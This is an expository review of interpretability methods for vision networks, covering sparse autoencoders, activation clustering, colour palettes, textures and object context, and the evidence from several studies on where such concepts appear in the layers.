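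The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared difference between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second is the sum of the amounts, multiplied by λ. If a direction barely improves the reconstruction, it adds more to the second term than it removes from the first, so training pushes its amount to zero. TopK designs instead enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest amounts.

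Each direction begins as an unnamed list of 768 numbers. To visualise it, Lim and colleagues rank ImageNet images by the direction's average amount over the patches and display the highest-ranked ones. They also multiply each patch by the direction's amount there, which darkens the irrelevant parts of the picture. In two photographs of the class "hen", one direction responded to the hen in both, another to yellow in one photograph, and a third to a net in the other. Assigning each whole image to a single cluster could have shown either what the two photographs share or how they differ, but not both.

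Lim and colleagues also measure how evenly the images that most strongly activate a direction are spread over the ImageNet labels. Directions whose images were concentrated on a few labels tended to represent a specific class, while those whose images were widely spread often represented a shared style. One direction responded to the printed word "milk". Many of the directions that responded rarely, weakly and to images with many different labels had no recognisable meaning.

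The reconstruction also loses information. When Lim and colleagues passed reconstructed activations to the rest of CLIP, its accuracy on ImageNet was 64.82%, compared with 68.25% with the original activations.

### Autoencoders at six layers of CLIP

In *VisualScratchpad*, a later tool, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) covered more of the network by training separate autoencoders at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of a larger CLIP transformer, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23. Each autoencoder expands 1,024 channels into 32,768 directions. They found directions for colours, simple textures and position in the image in the early layers, for objects with their shapes and patterns in the middle layers, and for whole scenes and events in the late layers. They report that this agrees with what they saw when they trained PatchSAE at different layers.

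The evidence consists of examples and doesn't include a count of each kind of direction in a layer. It would fit a layer where almost every direction represents a scene, or one where only a noticeable minority do. PatchSAE's directions for yellow and for a net came from the second-to-last layer of its network, so simple concepts don't disappear with depth. "Middle" is also a loose term here, because Lim and colleagues chose layer 18, three-quarters of the way through, for its close match to objects.

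*VisualScratchpad* gives an example of two concepts in one image. LLaVA-Next, a language model that receives images through CLIP, described a well-known optical illusion as a duck, although directions for rabbits were also active. Suppressing the duck directions and strengthening the rabbit ones made the model describe a rabbit instead. This is only one picture, but a method that gave it a single label would have left out one of the two animals.

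### One object in fragments

Autoencoders can also make the opposite mistake and split what people see as one thing. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show cases where a direction for a staircase or a painting responds to only some patches of the object. The autoencoder represents the other patches with different directions, which leaves holes in the map of where the first direction is active.

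They trace part of the problem to the loss, which adds up a separate term for each patch. This amounts to assuming that each patch's concepts are statistically independent of its neighbours' concepts. Shuffling the patches of an image together with their concept amounts would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour a direction that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered pieces. Real activations aren't independent in this way. In a vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image do.

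Clustering the positions of an image by k-means doesn't solve this, because k-means ignores their arrangement too. Mencattini and colleagues instead change the autoencoder. Their Spatial-SAE gives each patch two sets of amounts. It estimates the smooth part, *s*, from the neighbouring patches without looking at the patch itself. A local part, *r*, then accounts for what remains. For a thin pole in front of a wall, the smooth part would represent the wall and the local part the pole. Training penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part,

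$$\sum_{(i,j)} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of nearby patches. An opposite penalty encourages contrast in the local part.

The first test used artificial activations with 256 known concepts on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Mencattini and colleagues compared Spatial-SAE with a standard autoencoder 300 times for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. Spatial-SAE always came closer to the true concepts with two of these methods, and did so in at least 85% of comparisons on each measure with the other two. But the comparison was uneven, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local components separately while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. In a further test with 159 settings, receiving the components separately was enough by itself to beat the standard design in at least 98% of settings. Adding the spatial penalties improved the results again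 in 91% to 96% of settings at the weakest strength, but in only 64% to 79% at the strongest.

The second test used DINOv2 and ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined every object and surface. For each labelled category, the team found the direction that best picked out its patches. They then divided that direction's F1 score by the F1 of a classifier trained on the labels. F1 is high only if most of the right patches are found and few wrong ones are included. The table gives the results for TopK autoencoders.

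| Active directions per patch | Standard: variance explained (%) | Standard: relative F1 (%) | Spatial-SAE: variance explained (%) | Spatial-SAE: relative F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

When a standard autoencoder uses more directions per patch, it reconstructs the activations better but matches the human categories less well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions correspond to anything a person would name. Spatial-SAE matches the categories better in every row but leaves much more of the activation unexplained.

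It is less clear which design describes the network more accurately. Spatial-SAE produces smoother maps partly because its training rewards smoothness, and it can fill a hole using only the neighbours' activations. The human outlines can't show which design is more accurate either, because a network may represent the steps and the banister of a staircase separately. Mencattini and colleagues also report better interpretability scores, but a language model produced those ratings.

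### Broad concepts and narrow ones

One concept can also include another. A greyhound is a dog, so its activation might contain both a dog direction and a greyhound direction. Using one combined direction incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two separate ones. The greyhound direction then includes the general dog pattern, and the dog direction may stop responding to greyhounds.

Costa and colleagues address this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that they turned into an encoder. It works in steps:

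1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the direction *d* (scaled to length one) that matches the remainder *r* best, meaning that the product *d · r* is largest.
3. Record that product as the direction's amount, and subtract that much of the direction from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just used. Once the encoder has subtracted the "dog" direction, the next step can pick a direction that distinguishes this dog from others.

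For the invented zebra, matching pursuit correctly picks stripes first and then grass, but it gets the amounts wrong. In the units of the earlier table, it finds 3.4 of stripes and 1.92 of grass, when the true amounts are 3 and 2. The two directions overlap in the middle channel, so the first pick counts some of the grass as stripes.

Costa and colleagues tested the matching pursuit autoencoder on 20 artificial concepts, 11 broad and nine narrow, with three narrow concepts under each of three broad ones. Standard autoencoders merged the narrow concepts with the broad ones. A nested design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Matching pursuit preserved both the levels and these relations as long as concepts on the same level overlapped only moderately, but it too got worse when they overlapped strongly. The researchers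 don't claim that it is better for every purpose, and they say it may work poorly on networks without such a hierarchy.

They also found that it reconstructs activations from four vision networks better than standard autoencoders with the same number of active directions. Given the ADE20K results, better reconstruction is only weak evidence that its concepts are better. Mencattini and colleagues point out that matching pursuit still treats each patch independently, so it doesn't address the holes in a staircase.

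The nested design has been used more on real images. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, trained one with 8,192 directions on CLIP. The directions have a fixed order, and the loss requires each of several groups, all starting from the first direction, to reconstruct the activation by itself. This pushes broad concepts to the front of the order and details to the back. The method links concepts by checking which ones occur in the same patches. For example, "turtle" becomes the parent of "leatherback turtle" if at least 75% of the total activation of "leatherback turtle" falls on patches where "turtle" is also active.

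On PartImageNet, where people have outlined the parts of objects, INSIGHT's concepts scored 44.3 for overlap with a labelled part, compared with 32.2 for PatchSAE. The scores for consistently matching the same part across images were much closer, at 15.3 and 13.1. The nesting may not have caused either gain, because Wittenmayer and colleagues first average each patch's features with those of similar patches in the same image, which probably fills some holes before the features reach the autoencoder.

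### When to use a cluster and when to use a direction

A cluster is the better description when the combination itself is the concept. The colour palette of a blue mug on a white background is blue and white in certain proportions. Separate directions for blue and white would show how much of each colour is in a photograph, but the analyst would still have to group the photographs to find that the pairing recurs. Clusters also suit both small collections of images and image regions that contain only one thing, where there is little to separate.

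A direction is better than a cluster for representing a property that appears in many contexts and in different amounts, as stripes do on zebras, shirts and awnings. A direction also suits experimenters who want to suppress the stripes in an activation without affecting the grass.

Sometimes a cluster of directions is the most useful unit. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim and colleagues warn that removing one direction may leave a concept in place because a related direction also represents it. So they group directions that are active for the same words of a model's answer. For an underwater photograph, they found four groups, and suppressing any one group removed only the matching topic from the caption.

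## Colour palettes and textures

A colour palette is a concept whose members have the same dominant colours in similar proportions, whatever they depict. A photograph of a gull and one of an aeroplane have the same palette if both are mostly blue with a patch of white. A texture is a repeated surface pattern that people can recognise from its local statistics, whatever the exact arrangement. Almost any piece of a knitted jumper looks knitted if it contains a few stitches. Researchers usually call palettes and textures low-level concepts and expect to find them in early layers. The evidence supports this better for palettes than for textures, and both persist in later layers.

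### Telling them apart from similar properties

A palette is a combination of colours across an image or region, while a single colour belongs to a point or a patch. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares networks with a model of human colour naming that describes each colour by its hue, saturation (how vivid it is) and intensity (brightness). The model draws on a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 overlapping categories. It labels colours at the extremes of intensity "black" or "white" whatever their hue, and colours with very low saturation some kind of grey. White therefore depends partly on brightness, which makes a white palette hard to distinguish from a bright picture. A plain background differs from both because it is a region with almost no variation, and it can have any colour.

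Texture differs from shape because shape depends on where things are. Cutting up a photograph of a wicker chair and rearranging the pieces destroys the shape of the chair but leaves the wickerwork visible. Texture also differs from material, since a leopard-print shirt has much the same pattern as a leopard but is made of cotton. Unlike an object part, such as a wheel, a texture has no outline or usual place in a larger object.

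An experimenter could separate several of these properties by editing the images in a cluster and checking which edited copies still fall into that cluster. The table shows how each edit changes the image.

| Property | Greyscale copy | All pixels shuffled | Large tiles shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour palette | Lost, unless black, white or grey | Kept | Kept |
| Overall brightness | Kept | Kept | Kept |
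| Plain background | Kept | Lost | Partly kept |
| Texture | Mostly kept | Lost | Mostly kept |
| Shape | Kept | Lost | Lost |

Shuffled pictures look unlike anything in the training data, so their activations may move for that reason alone. A shuffled copy that stays in the cluster is therefore better evidence than one that leaves it.

### White studios, zebras and dogs

The number of white-background clusters that Bäuerle and colleagues found in Inception-V3 depended on how they pooled the activations. These clusters could represent a white palette, high brightness or plain surroundings. A white mug in a white studio has all three properties, so other photographs are needed to tell which one a cluster represents. A polar bear on snow is white and bright, but its surroundings are not quite plain. The same mug in front of a smooth, dark grey wall has plain surroundings but little white. A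 pale yellow wall can be about as bright as a white one. If a cluster includes the bear but neither wall, "white palette" is the best description.

A cluster that contains only zebras could represent either stripes or zebras, because zebra stripes nearly always appear with a zebra. A concept for stripes should also include awnings and shirts, while Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that a zebra concept might combine stripes with legs and other animal features.

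TCAV tests a concept supplied by the user, who can avoid part of this problem by collecting stripes from many kinds of object. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that stripes mattered more to the "zebra" score than dots or zigzags did. Dots initially scored high at one layer too, so the team repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5, which removed the result for dots.

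A network's representation of stripes can also reflect the objects they appear on. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear pinstriped suits and ties. The word "striped" may therefore cover several groups of activations.

The concepts "fur" and "dog" overlap, but a concept for fur should also include cats and sheepskin rugs and leave out hairless dogs. Bäuerle and colleagues traced dog photographs through a small network trained on CIFAR10. In a figure caption, they call the cluster in the first layer "brown and white animals" and the one in the second layer "furry animals", but in the main text they describe the same clusters as containing "animals" and "animal heads". Only the caption's name implies that the first-layer cluster is partly a colour palette. The second-layer cluster is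 a texture if its members share fur, but an object part if they share heads. The images alone are not enough to determine which name is right.

### Clusters in an early and a late layer of SigLIP

The most direct demonstration of palette and texture clusters comes from work on image generation. In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet's validation images through SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, and took the activations at layers 6 and 26. At each layer, an image has 729 positions with 1,152 channels each. The researchers averaged each channel over the positions and grouped the images by k-means with *K* = 1,000.

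At layer 6, some clusters consisted mainly of red or blue images. Another contained images with scaly surfaces, and another contained grid-like patterns, such as window screens and the mesh on monitors. At layer 26, the clusters grouped images by what they depicted.

The comparison used the same images, pooling, and numbers of channels and clusters at both layers, so only the depth changed. Averaging also suits palettes, as the invented studio and sky photographs illustrated.

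The evidence is a few displayed clusters out of 1,000, with no count of how many were about colour, texture or something else. The texture clusters may also overlap with object categories. "Window screen" is an ImageNet label, and the collection contains many snakes and lizards, so a scaly cluster could be partly a reptile cluster. Counting the labels in each cluster would show how large this overlap is. A cluster of red images with hundreds of different labels would be strong evidence for a palette.

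Comparing only two layers doesn't show where the change happens either. Song and colleagues also measured how similar each image's pooled activations were between every pair of layers. Layers 1 to 7 were similar to each other, as were layers 8 to 17. This suggests that the representation changes after layers 7 and 17, but these similarities don't show what changes.

Song and colleagues' main experiment gives some indirect support. They trained networks to rebuild images from an intermediate layer while preserving the meaning represented in a late one. In all six kinds of network, images rebuilt from a layer a quarter of the way through were closest to the originals. For a CLIP network, the error was 0.87 at a quarter of the depth, 1.80 at half and 3.58 at three-quarters, on a measure that compares the statistics of rebuilt and original images. Colour and surface detail therefore seem easiest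 to preserve in early layers when the late layers must represent meaning. But a late layer can preserve fine detail if its training requires it. When they trained SigLIP only to rebuild images, layer 26 did about as well as layer 6 (0.27 and 0.29).

### Colour and texture in ResNet-50

In *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021) compared all five stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They wanted to add colours and patterns to an online clothes shop's search without training a new network each time. They collected 100 clothing images for each of ten colours and ten patterns, including striped, polka dot, paisley, argyle, leopard and sequin.

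For each image, the classifier averaged each channel's activations over all positions in the image. It then gave each garment the most common label among the five labelled images with the closest averages. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Block | Colour accuracy (%) | Texture accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (first convolution) | 90.0 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 93.9 |
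| 5 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

Results are best at block two for colour and at block four for texture. In a separate test, HDBSCAN formed clusters without using the labels. The clusters' agreement with the colour labels again peaked at block two, while their agreement with the texture labels rose from block one to block four.

The exact peaks are less certain than the overall pattern. With 1,000 images, each accuracy varies randomly by around 0.8 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between blocks two and three for colour. For texture, blocks four and five are only 1.4 points apart. But colour's fall from 93.7% to 78.4% and texture's rise from 58.7% to over 90% are far too large to be chance.

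Small receptive fields in the early layers probably explain much of why texture emerges later in the network than colour. A single pixel is enough to show a colour, but a texture pattern covers a larger area. The first convolution's small window may hold the edge of an argyle diamond but rarely the whole diamond.

Each garment had only one colour label, so the experiment tests dominant colour more than palette. Its search results come closer to showing how colour and texture differ. Baloian and colleagues searched for garments similar to a given one, using either the colour layer or the texture layer. From the second row of results on, the colour search returned garments without the original garment's pattern. The texture search returned the correct pattern, but on grey and blue clothes. Which garments count as similar therefore depends on the layer's depth. A search combining both layers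 returned red dresses with white dots.

### Colour in late layers

The last block may still hold the colour information that seems to be lost in the fall from 93.7% to 78.4%. The nearest-neighbour method counts every channel equally, so differences in other channels can outweigh differences in colour. In a hypothetical late layer, one channel is 2 for red garments and 0 for the rest, and another 100 channels represent other properties. If two garments typically differ by 1 in each of those 100 channels, the squared distance is 100 between two red garments and 104 between a red and a blue one. Small variations in the other channels would often make the blue garment the closer one, even though the red channel alone perfectly separates red garments from the rest.

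Training lets the linear classifiers in TCAV give more weight to the useful channels. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately these classifiers recognised concepts in held-out images at each layer. Classifiers for objects became more accurate in higher layers, while those for colours were accurate throughout the network. Other layers can therefore represent colour even if one layer is best for forming colour clusters.

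Sparse autoencoders lead to a similar conclusion. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of five layers of InceptionV1, from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each of these layers has parallel branches with windows of different sizes and joins their outputs into one list of channels. Mixed4d, the sixth of the network's nine such layers, still had directions for colours. These drew largely on the branch with one-by-one windows, while directions for animals drew mostly on the branch with five-by-five windows. This division makes sense because recognising colour doesn't require spatial information beyond what earlier layers have represented, and a one-by-one window adds none.

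Bozoukov's short study gives examples of colour directions but does not count them all. To save computing time, the autoencoders were trained on only the ten strongest positions in each image, since most positions showed background. Directions for background colours, such as the blue of a sky or the green of a lawn, may therefore be missing.

Igali and Shamoi tested 11 vision transformers with 330 standard colour samples, shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They checked whether the distances between colours in each network ranked in the same order as in a model of human colour naming. All the networks already had this structure in their early layers, but how well they kept it towards the output varied with their training.

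The colour samples also provide an easy test of clustering, since the spheres differed only in colour. Igali and Shamoi grouped the final activations by k-means and compared the clusters with the colour names. The 11 networks scored between 0.27 and 0.36, where random groupings score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Even a cluster that depends only on colour may therefore not match a colour name.

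In a test on 7,744 photographs, linear classifiers used networks' final activations to predict the colour of the main object and that of the background. For networks trained with language, such as CLIP and SigLIP, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object. Networks trained to fill in hidden patches had almost no such gap. Late colour information in a CLIP-like network may therefore describe the main object more than the palette of the whole picture.

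### Colours and the objects that usually have them

In shallow layers, a colour palette can serve as a rough substitute for an object. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) changed one layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier so that chosen concepts lined up with separate channels. The modified layer first shifts and rescales its activations so that no two channels are correlated. It then rotates them so that example images of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's channel. The concepts came from cropped photographs of objects.

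With the module at layer 16, the images that scored highest on the aeroplane channel all showed aeroplanes. At layer 2, they typically had a white or grey object in the middle of a blue background. This is a clear example of a palette, since describing it takes more than one colour. At the same layer, the highest-scoring images for "bedroom" had warm colours, and those for "person" had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

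Two photographs show how this substitute fails. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "aeroplane" than for "bed" at the lower layers, but the order reversed in a deeper module. A sunset ranked high for "bedroom" and low for "aeroplane" at layer 2 because it had warm colours instead of the usual blue sky. Its aeroplane ranking rose at deeper layers, perhaps because the network used skies to detect aeroplanes.

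The module forces a layer to represent an object as well as it can, so an unmodified layer might not form these palettes by itself. The result also depends on how the method turns a channel's grid of values into one score, and other ways of doing this produced images with different characteristics. Still, the experiment shows that an early channel labelled "bedroom" may contain little more than orange and yellow.

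In late layers, apparent colour information may come from recognising an object. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, tested this with greyscale photographs. They collected 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as yellow for bananas, and aimed for five images of each. They evened out the brightness values in the greyscale images and trained linear classifiers to predict the typical colour from a network's activations. The test objects never appeared in the classifier's training data, so a classifier tested on bananas could learn "yellow" only from other things, such as lemons and daffodils.

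For the Base version of DINOv2, accuracy at the best layer was 77.0% with colour photographs and 43.8% with the processed greyscale ones. Always answering "white", the most common label, would score 14.0%. As a check, the team also converted photographs with false colours, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. The classifiers could barely recover the false colour from these, but they predicted the object's typical colour about as well as from greyscale copies of the normal photographs. The colour information left in the greyscale images therefore came from the kind of object, or from surface features that go with it, and not from traces of the original colour.

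A late layer may thus represent "yellow" partly as "the sort of thing that is yellow", though visible colour still added more than 30 percentage points. This matters for interpreting colour classifiers in late layers, especially if the examples of red are mostly strawberries and fire engines. A simple test is to make greyscale copies of the images in a supposedly red cluster. If the copies stay in the cluster, it is not purely a palette.

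### Textures as correlations between channels

A common way to describe a texture is to measure which channels are active together. If $F_{im}$ is the activation of channel *i* at position *m*, the Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

Each entry is the product of two channels' activations at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places. Because it is a sum, rearranging the positions doesn't change it.

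In an invented example, a layer has four positions and two channels, one for horizontal lines and one for vertical lines. Cloth A has horizontal stripes on its left half and vertical stripes on its right. Cloth B is checked on its left half and plain on its right.

| Cloth | Horizontal channel | Vertical channel | Mean of each channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
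| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Mean pooling cannot distinguish the cloths, but their Gram matrices differ:

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries show that horizontal and vertical lines occur together only in the checked cloth. The matrix does not record which half has the checks, but it still reflects some spatial arrangement because each activation summarises a small area of the image. In later layers this area is larger, so the matrix can describe how threads form a weave as well as how edges form a thread.

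Gatys and colleagues introduced this description in 2015, along with a method for demonstrating it. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices at several layers match those of a real photograph. The resulting picture can show a convincing version of the same surface in a different layout, as the definition of a texture requires.

De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether Gram matrices also group textures as people do. They used 5,640 photographs, 120 for each of 47 labels such as "blotchy", "striped", "woven" and "scaly". The labels came from people's descriptions of the surfaces. The team ran the photographs through 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and computed the Gram matrices at five comparable depths in each. They then used hierarchical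 clustering to divide the photographs into 47 groups at each depth.

They compared the clusters with the labels using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a photograph's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. With 47 equally common labels, the maximum is log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. For most networks, the score rose with depth and was highest at the last of the five layers. But no network exceeded about 2.7 bits, which is equivalent to narrowing 47 equally likely labels down to about seven.

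De Paolis and colleagues conclude that Gram matrices are far from a perfect description of human texture categories. The labels probably account for some of the shortfall. Annotators could give one photograph several descriptions, such as both woven and striped, but the test counts only one as correct.

The team also compared each network's best score with its ratings as a model of the brain's visual system. They found no significant correlation, and so no sign that more brain-like networks group textures in a more human way, though twelve networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

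Late layers can hold good texture information and still represent shape. De Paolis and colleagues discuss a 2019 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet classifiers tend to rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Later work suggested that the layers represent both, and that the preference for texture arises mainly where the network turns its final activations into a decision, so measuring what a layer represents cannot reveal that preference.

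### Why the studies give different depths for texture

The three main studies found texture at different depths: in an early layer of SigLIP, at block four of ResNet-50, and mostly at the last layer tested in the Gram-matrix comparison. The studies also differ in almost every other way.

| Study | Features | Images | Measure | Depths compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | Channel averages | ImageNet photographs | Visual inspection of 1,000 clusters | Layers 6 and 26 |
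| Baloian and colleagues | Channel averages | Clothes with ten patterns | Labels of the five nearest images | All five blocks |
| De Paolis and colleagues | Gram matrices | Surfaces with 47 descriptions | Match between 47 clusters and labels | Five layers in each of 12 networks |

The ImageNet photographs in the SigLIP study differ in many ways besides texture. K-means groups images by their largest differences, so at layer 26 the difference between a dog and a teapot can easily outweigh the difference between smooth and scaly, though the activations may still contain texture information. Clothes are more alike in other respects, so a repeated pattern has more influence on the distances between their late activations. Finding texture clusters at layer 6 doesn't show that layer 6 separates textures better than layer 12 or 20, since Song and colleagues clustered neither.

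The measures also differ in how they treat a category that splits into several groups. Baloian and colleagues' method needs only a few similar garments near each test image, so a "squared" category could consist of separate groups for large and small checks and still score well. Clustering into exactly 47 groups penalises such a split, because the extra group takes the place of another category. This may partly explain why accuracy on the clothes exceeded 90% while the Gram-matrix clusters reached only half their maximum score. The clothes test also had far fewer categories.

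The choice of features affects the depth at which texture peaks. Channel averages can represent a check pattern only if some channel responds to the whole pattern, which requires a layer with a large enough receptive field. Gram matrices can capture the pattern in earlier layers, from channels that respond to its separate lines. This alone would make texture peak earlier with Gram matrices, so the later peak must have another cause.

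The photographs are a plausible cause of the disagreement. "Honeycombed" is one of the 47 descriptions, and a late layer that represents honeycombs as objects could group many of those photographs correctly without representing their surface very well. Recognising the object would not help to group a paisley shirt with a paisley sock. Testing channel averages and Gram matrices on the same clothes, at every block of the same network, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the features and how much from the images.

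## Objects, their parts and their surroundings

A layer could represent several kinds of thing in a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a yellow-brown freshwater fish. If the label is "tench", the fish is the *whole object*, and its tail fin is an *object part*, a piece with a usual place in the whole. The *background* is whatever lies behind the things in front, here a lake and some trees. The *scene* is the kind of place or event the whole photograph shows, such as a fishing trip. *Object context* is the surroundings or companions that usually occur with an object and that the network represents with it or uses to recognise it.

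Whether something is a part or context depends on the object in question. The angler's hands are parts of a person but context for the tench. They aren't background, so an experimenter who replaced the lake would leave them in place. Background isn't always context either. A brick wall behind one tench is unlikely to matter, because tench rarely appear with brick walls.

### When context helps and when it replaces the object

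Surroundings carry real information about objects, so using context isn't a mistake in itself. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks on edited ImageNet photographs. When they moved objects onto plain black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. They also erased the objects and filled the holes with plausible surroundings. Six representative networks still assigned the erased object's label to 13.3% of these photographs on average, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels.

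Next, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights that ten classifiers use to compute the two classes' scores. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related ones, and it fell as pairs became less related in all 35 networks. This trend is an average. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object and background became less related.

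*Noise or Signal* (2020), an earlier study of ImageNet backgrounds, reports that more accurate networks gained more from backgrounds and were less affected when the backgrounds changed. A network can therefore use context well without depending on it. But when backgrounds were chosen to mislead them, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of images whose foregrounds they could classify correctly.

Context becomes a *shortcut* when it replaces the object. For the tench, four kinds of photograph would separate the two cases:

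| Photograph | People only help | People replace the fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tench in someone's hands | "Tench" | "Tench" |
| Tench in water | "Tench", perhaps with a lower score | Another label |
| Trout in someone's hands | Another label | "Tench" |
| Empty hands | Another label | "Tench" |

A real network can match neither column exactly. One that needs both the fish and the hands would misclassify the tench in water but get the trout and the empty hands right.

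In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs like those in the last row, such as bird feeders without a hummingbird, for 100 ImageNet classes. A network that classifies one of these feeders as a hummingbird is clearly taking a shortcut. The collection can't show how often this happens with ordinary feeders, because the team picked as candidates the photographs, out of nine million, that most strongly activated the suspected shortcut.

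A classifier's errors on photographs of an object without its usual context are harder to interpret, because the object itself may also look different. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, examined a classifier that did worse on cups without dining tables. The cups on tables also took up more of the picture than cups in sports stadiums. The classifier may have done worse because the table was absent, or because the cup shrank to a few pixels when the photograph was resized.

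### People holding fish

The best-known case of object context in a cluster comes from Bäuerle and colleagues, who grouped whole images by their pooled activations. In the last block of ResNet-50 V2, they found a cluster of images of people holding fish. In the prediction layer, some of the clusters for fish labels also contained only images of people holding fish, and none of fish under water. The team found that almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench showed a person with the fish, because anglers like to be photographed with a tench they have caught.

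Such photographs could produce the cluster in two ways. Training strengthens features that separate tench from the other labels, so the network could learn to use fingers, faces and jackets as evidence of tench if nearly every tench appears with them. Alternatively, the network could recognise tench purely by their scales and fins but still represent people, because people appear in photographs of many ImageNet classes. Two photographs of anglers with fish would then produce similar activations even if the people had no effect on the "tench" score.

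Other methods suggest that people do affect it. In *Summit* (2019), Hohman and colleagues mapped the channels that contribute most to each label. For "tench", they found many channels that responded to fingers, hands and people, and none that responded to fish or water. The map for "lionfish" also lacked fish features, so a network may recognise a fish without having any channel that a person would call a fish detector.

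Researchers can also alter the pixels of a photograph until its "tench" score rises, and see what appears. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), this added human fingers and even faces to pictures of fish. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same for "tench" with a different method. People in a picture can evidently raise the score, but these experiments don't show how high it is without them.

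Bäuerle and colleagues write only that the cluster "could be problematic", since the network might have learned the context instead of the fish. Their clusters can't show whether it did, partly because a small sample may include few or no photographs of a rare kind. Their sample has about a dozen tench photographs, and perhaps one would show the fish in water, so a separate cluster could hardly form, however well the network recognised such fish.

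Plumb and colleagues tested the question directly. They collected new photographs from Google Images and counted how many an ImageNet classifier labelled correctly:

| Photograph | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Tench held by people | 40 of 40 |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 |
| Tench under water | 35 of 40 |

This classifier clearly doesn't need people in the photograph to recognise a tench. It may do slightly worse on fish under water, but the evidence from so few photographs is weak. If its true accuracy were the same for held and submerged fish, a gap this large would still appear in about one in 18 such comparisons. If the gap is real, murky water could explain it just as well as the absence of hands. Plumb and colleagues don't name the network, so it may not be the one in which the cluster was found, but their result shows that a classifier trained on these photographs can do well on fish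 in water.

The cluster also suggests that the shortcut is limited. Bäuerle and colleagues found people holding fish in the clusters for several fish labels, so a network can't distinguish a tench from those other fish by the hands alone. A network that separates these labels must be using something else, probably features of the fish itself.

A network could fail to recognise a fish even in water and still have a concept of the fish. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer that had mislabelled some of their pasted objects. In some of these errors, many patches still indicated the right object, but the class token, which the network uses to compute its scores, did not. Re-ranking the answers by the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they used to develop the method.

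Newer models also depend on the surroundings of tench, though not only on people. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal language models, which take both images and text, and measured how much worse they perceived an object when a given cue was missing. GPT-4 proposed 32 cues per class. The largest gaps for tench ranged from 5.3 to 22.0 percentage points, for reeds, a fishing rod, a net and a dock. Reporting only the largest of many gaps tends to exaggerate the effect, but the largest gaps for the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, were only 0 to 6.7 points.

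### Whole photographs and cut-out segments

The fish cluster could appear only because the method pooled activations over the whole photograph, including both the fish and the people. Suppose a layer has four positions and three channels, for people, fish and water. In a photograph of an angler, the person fills two positions, the fish one and the water one. The channel averages are then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), whether the fish is a tench or a pike. A photograph of a tench under water gives (0, 0.25, 0.75). The two angler photographs are therefore at distance 0 from each other, while the two tench photographs are 0.71 apart, so pooling groups the photographs by what appears with the fish rather than by species.

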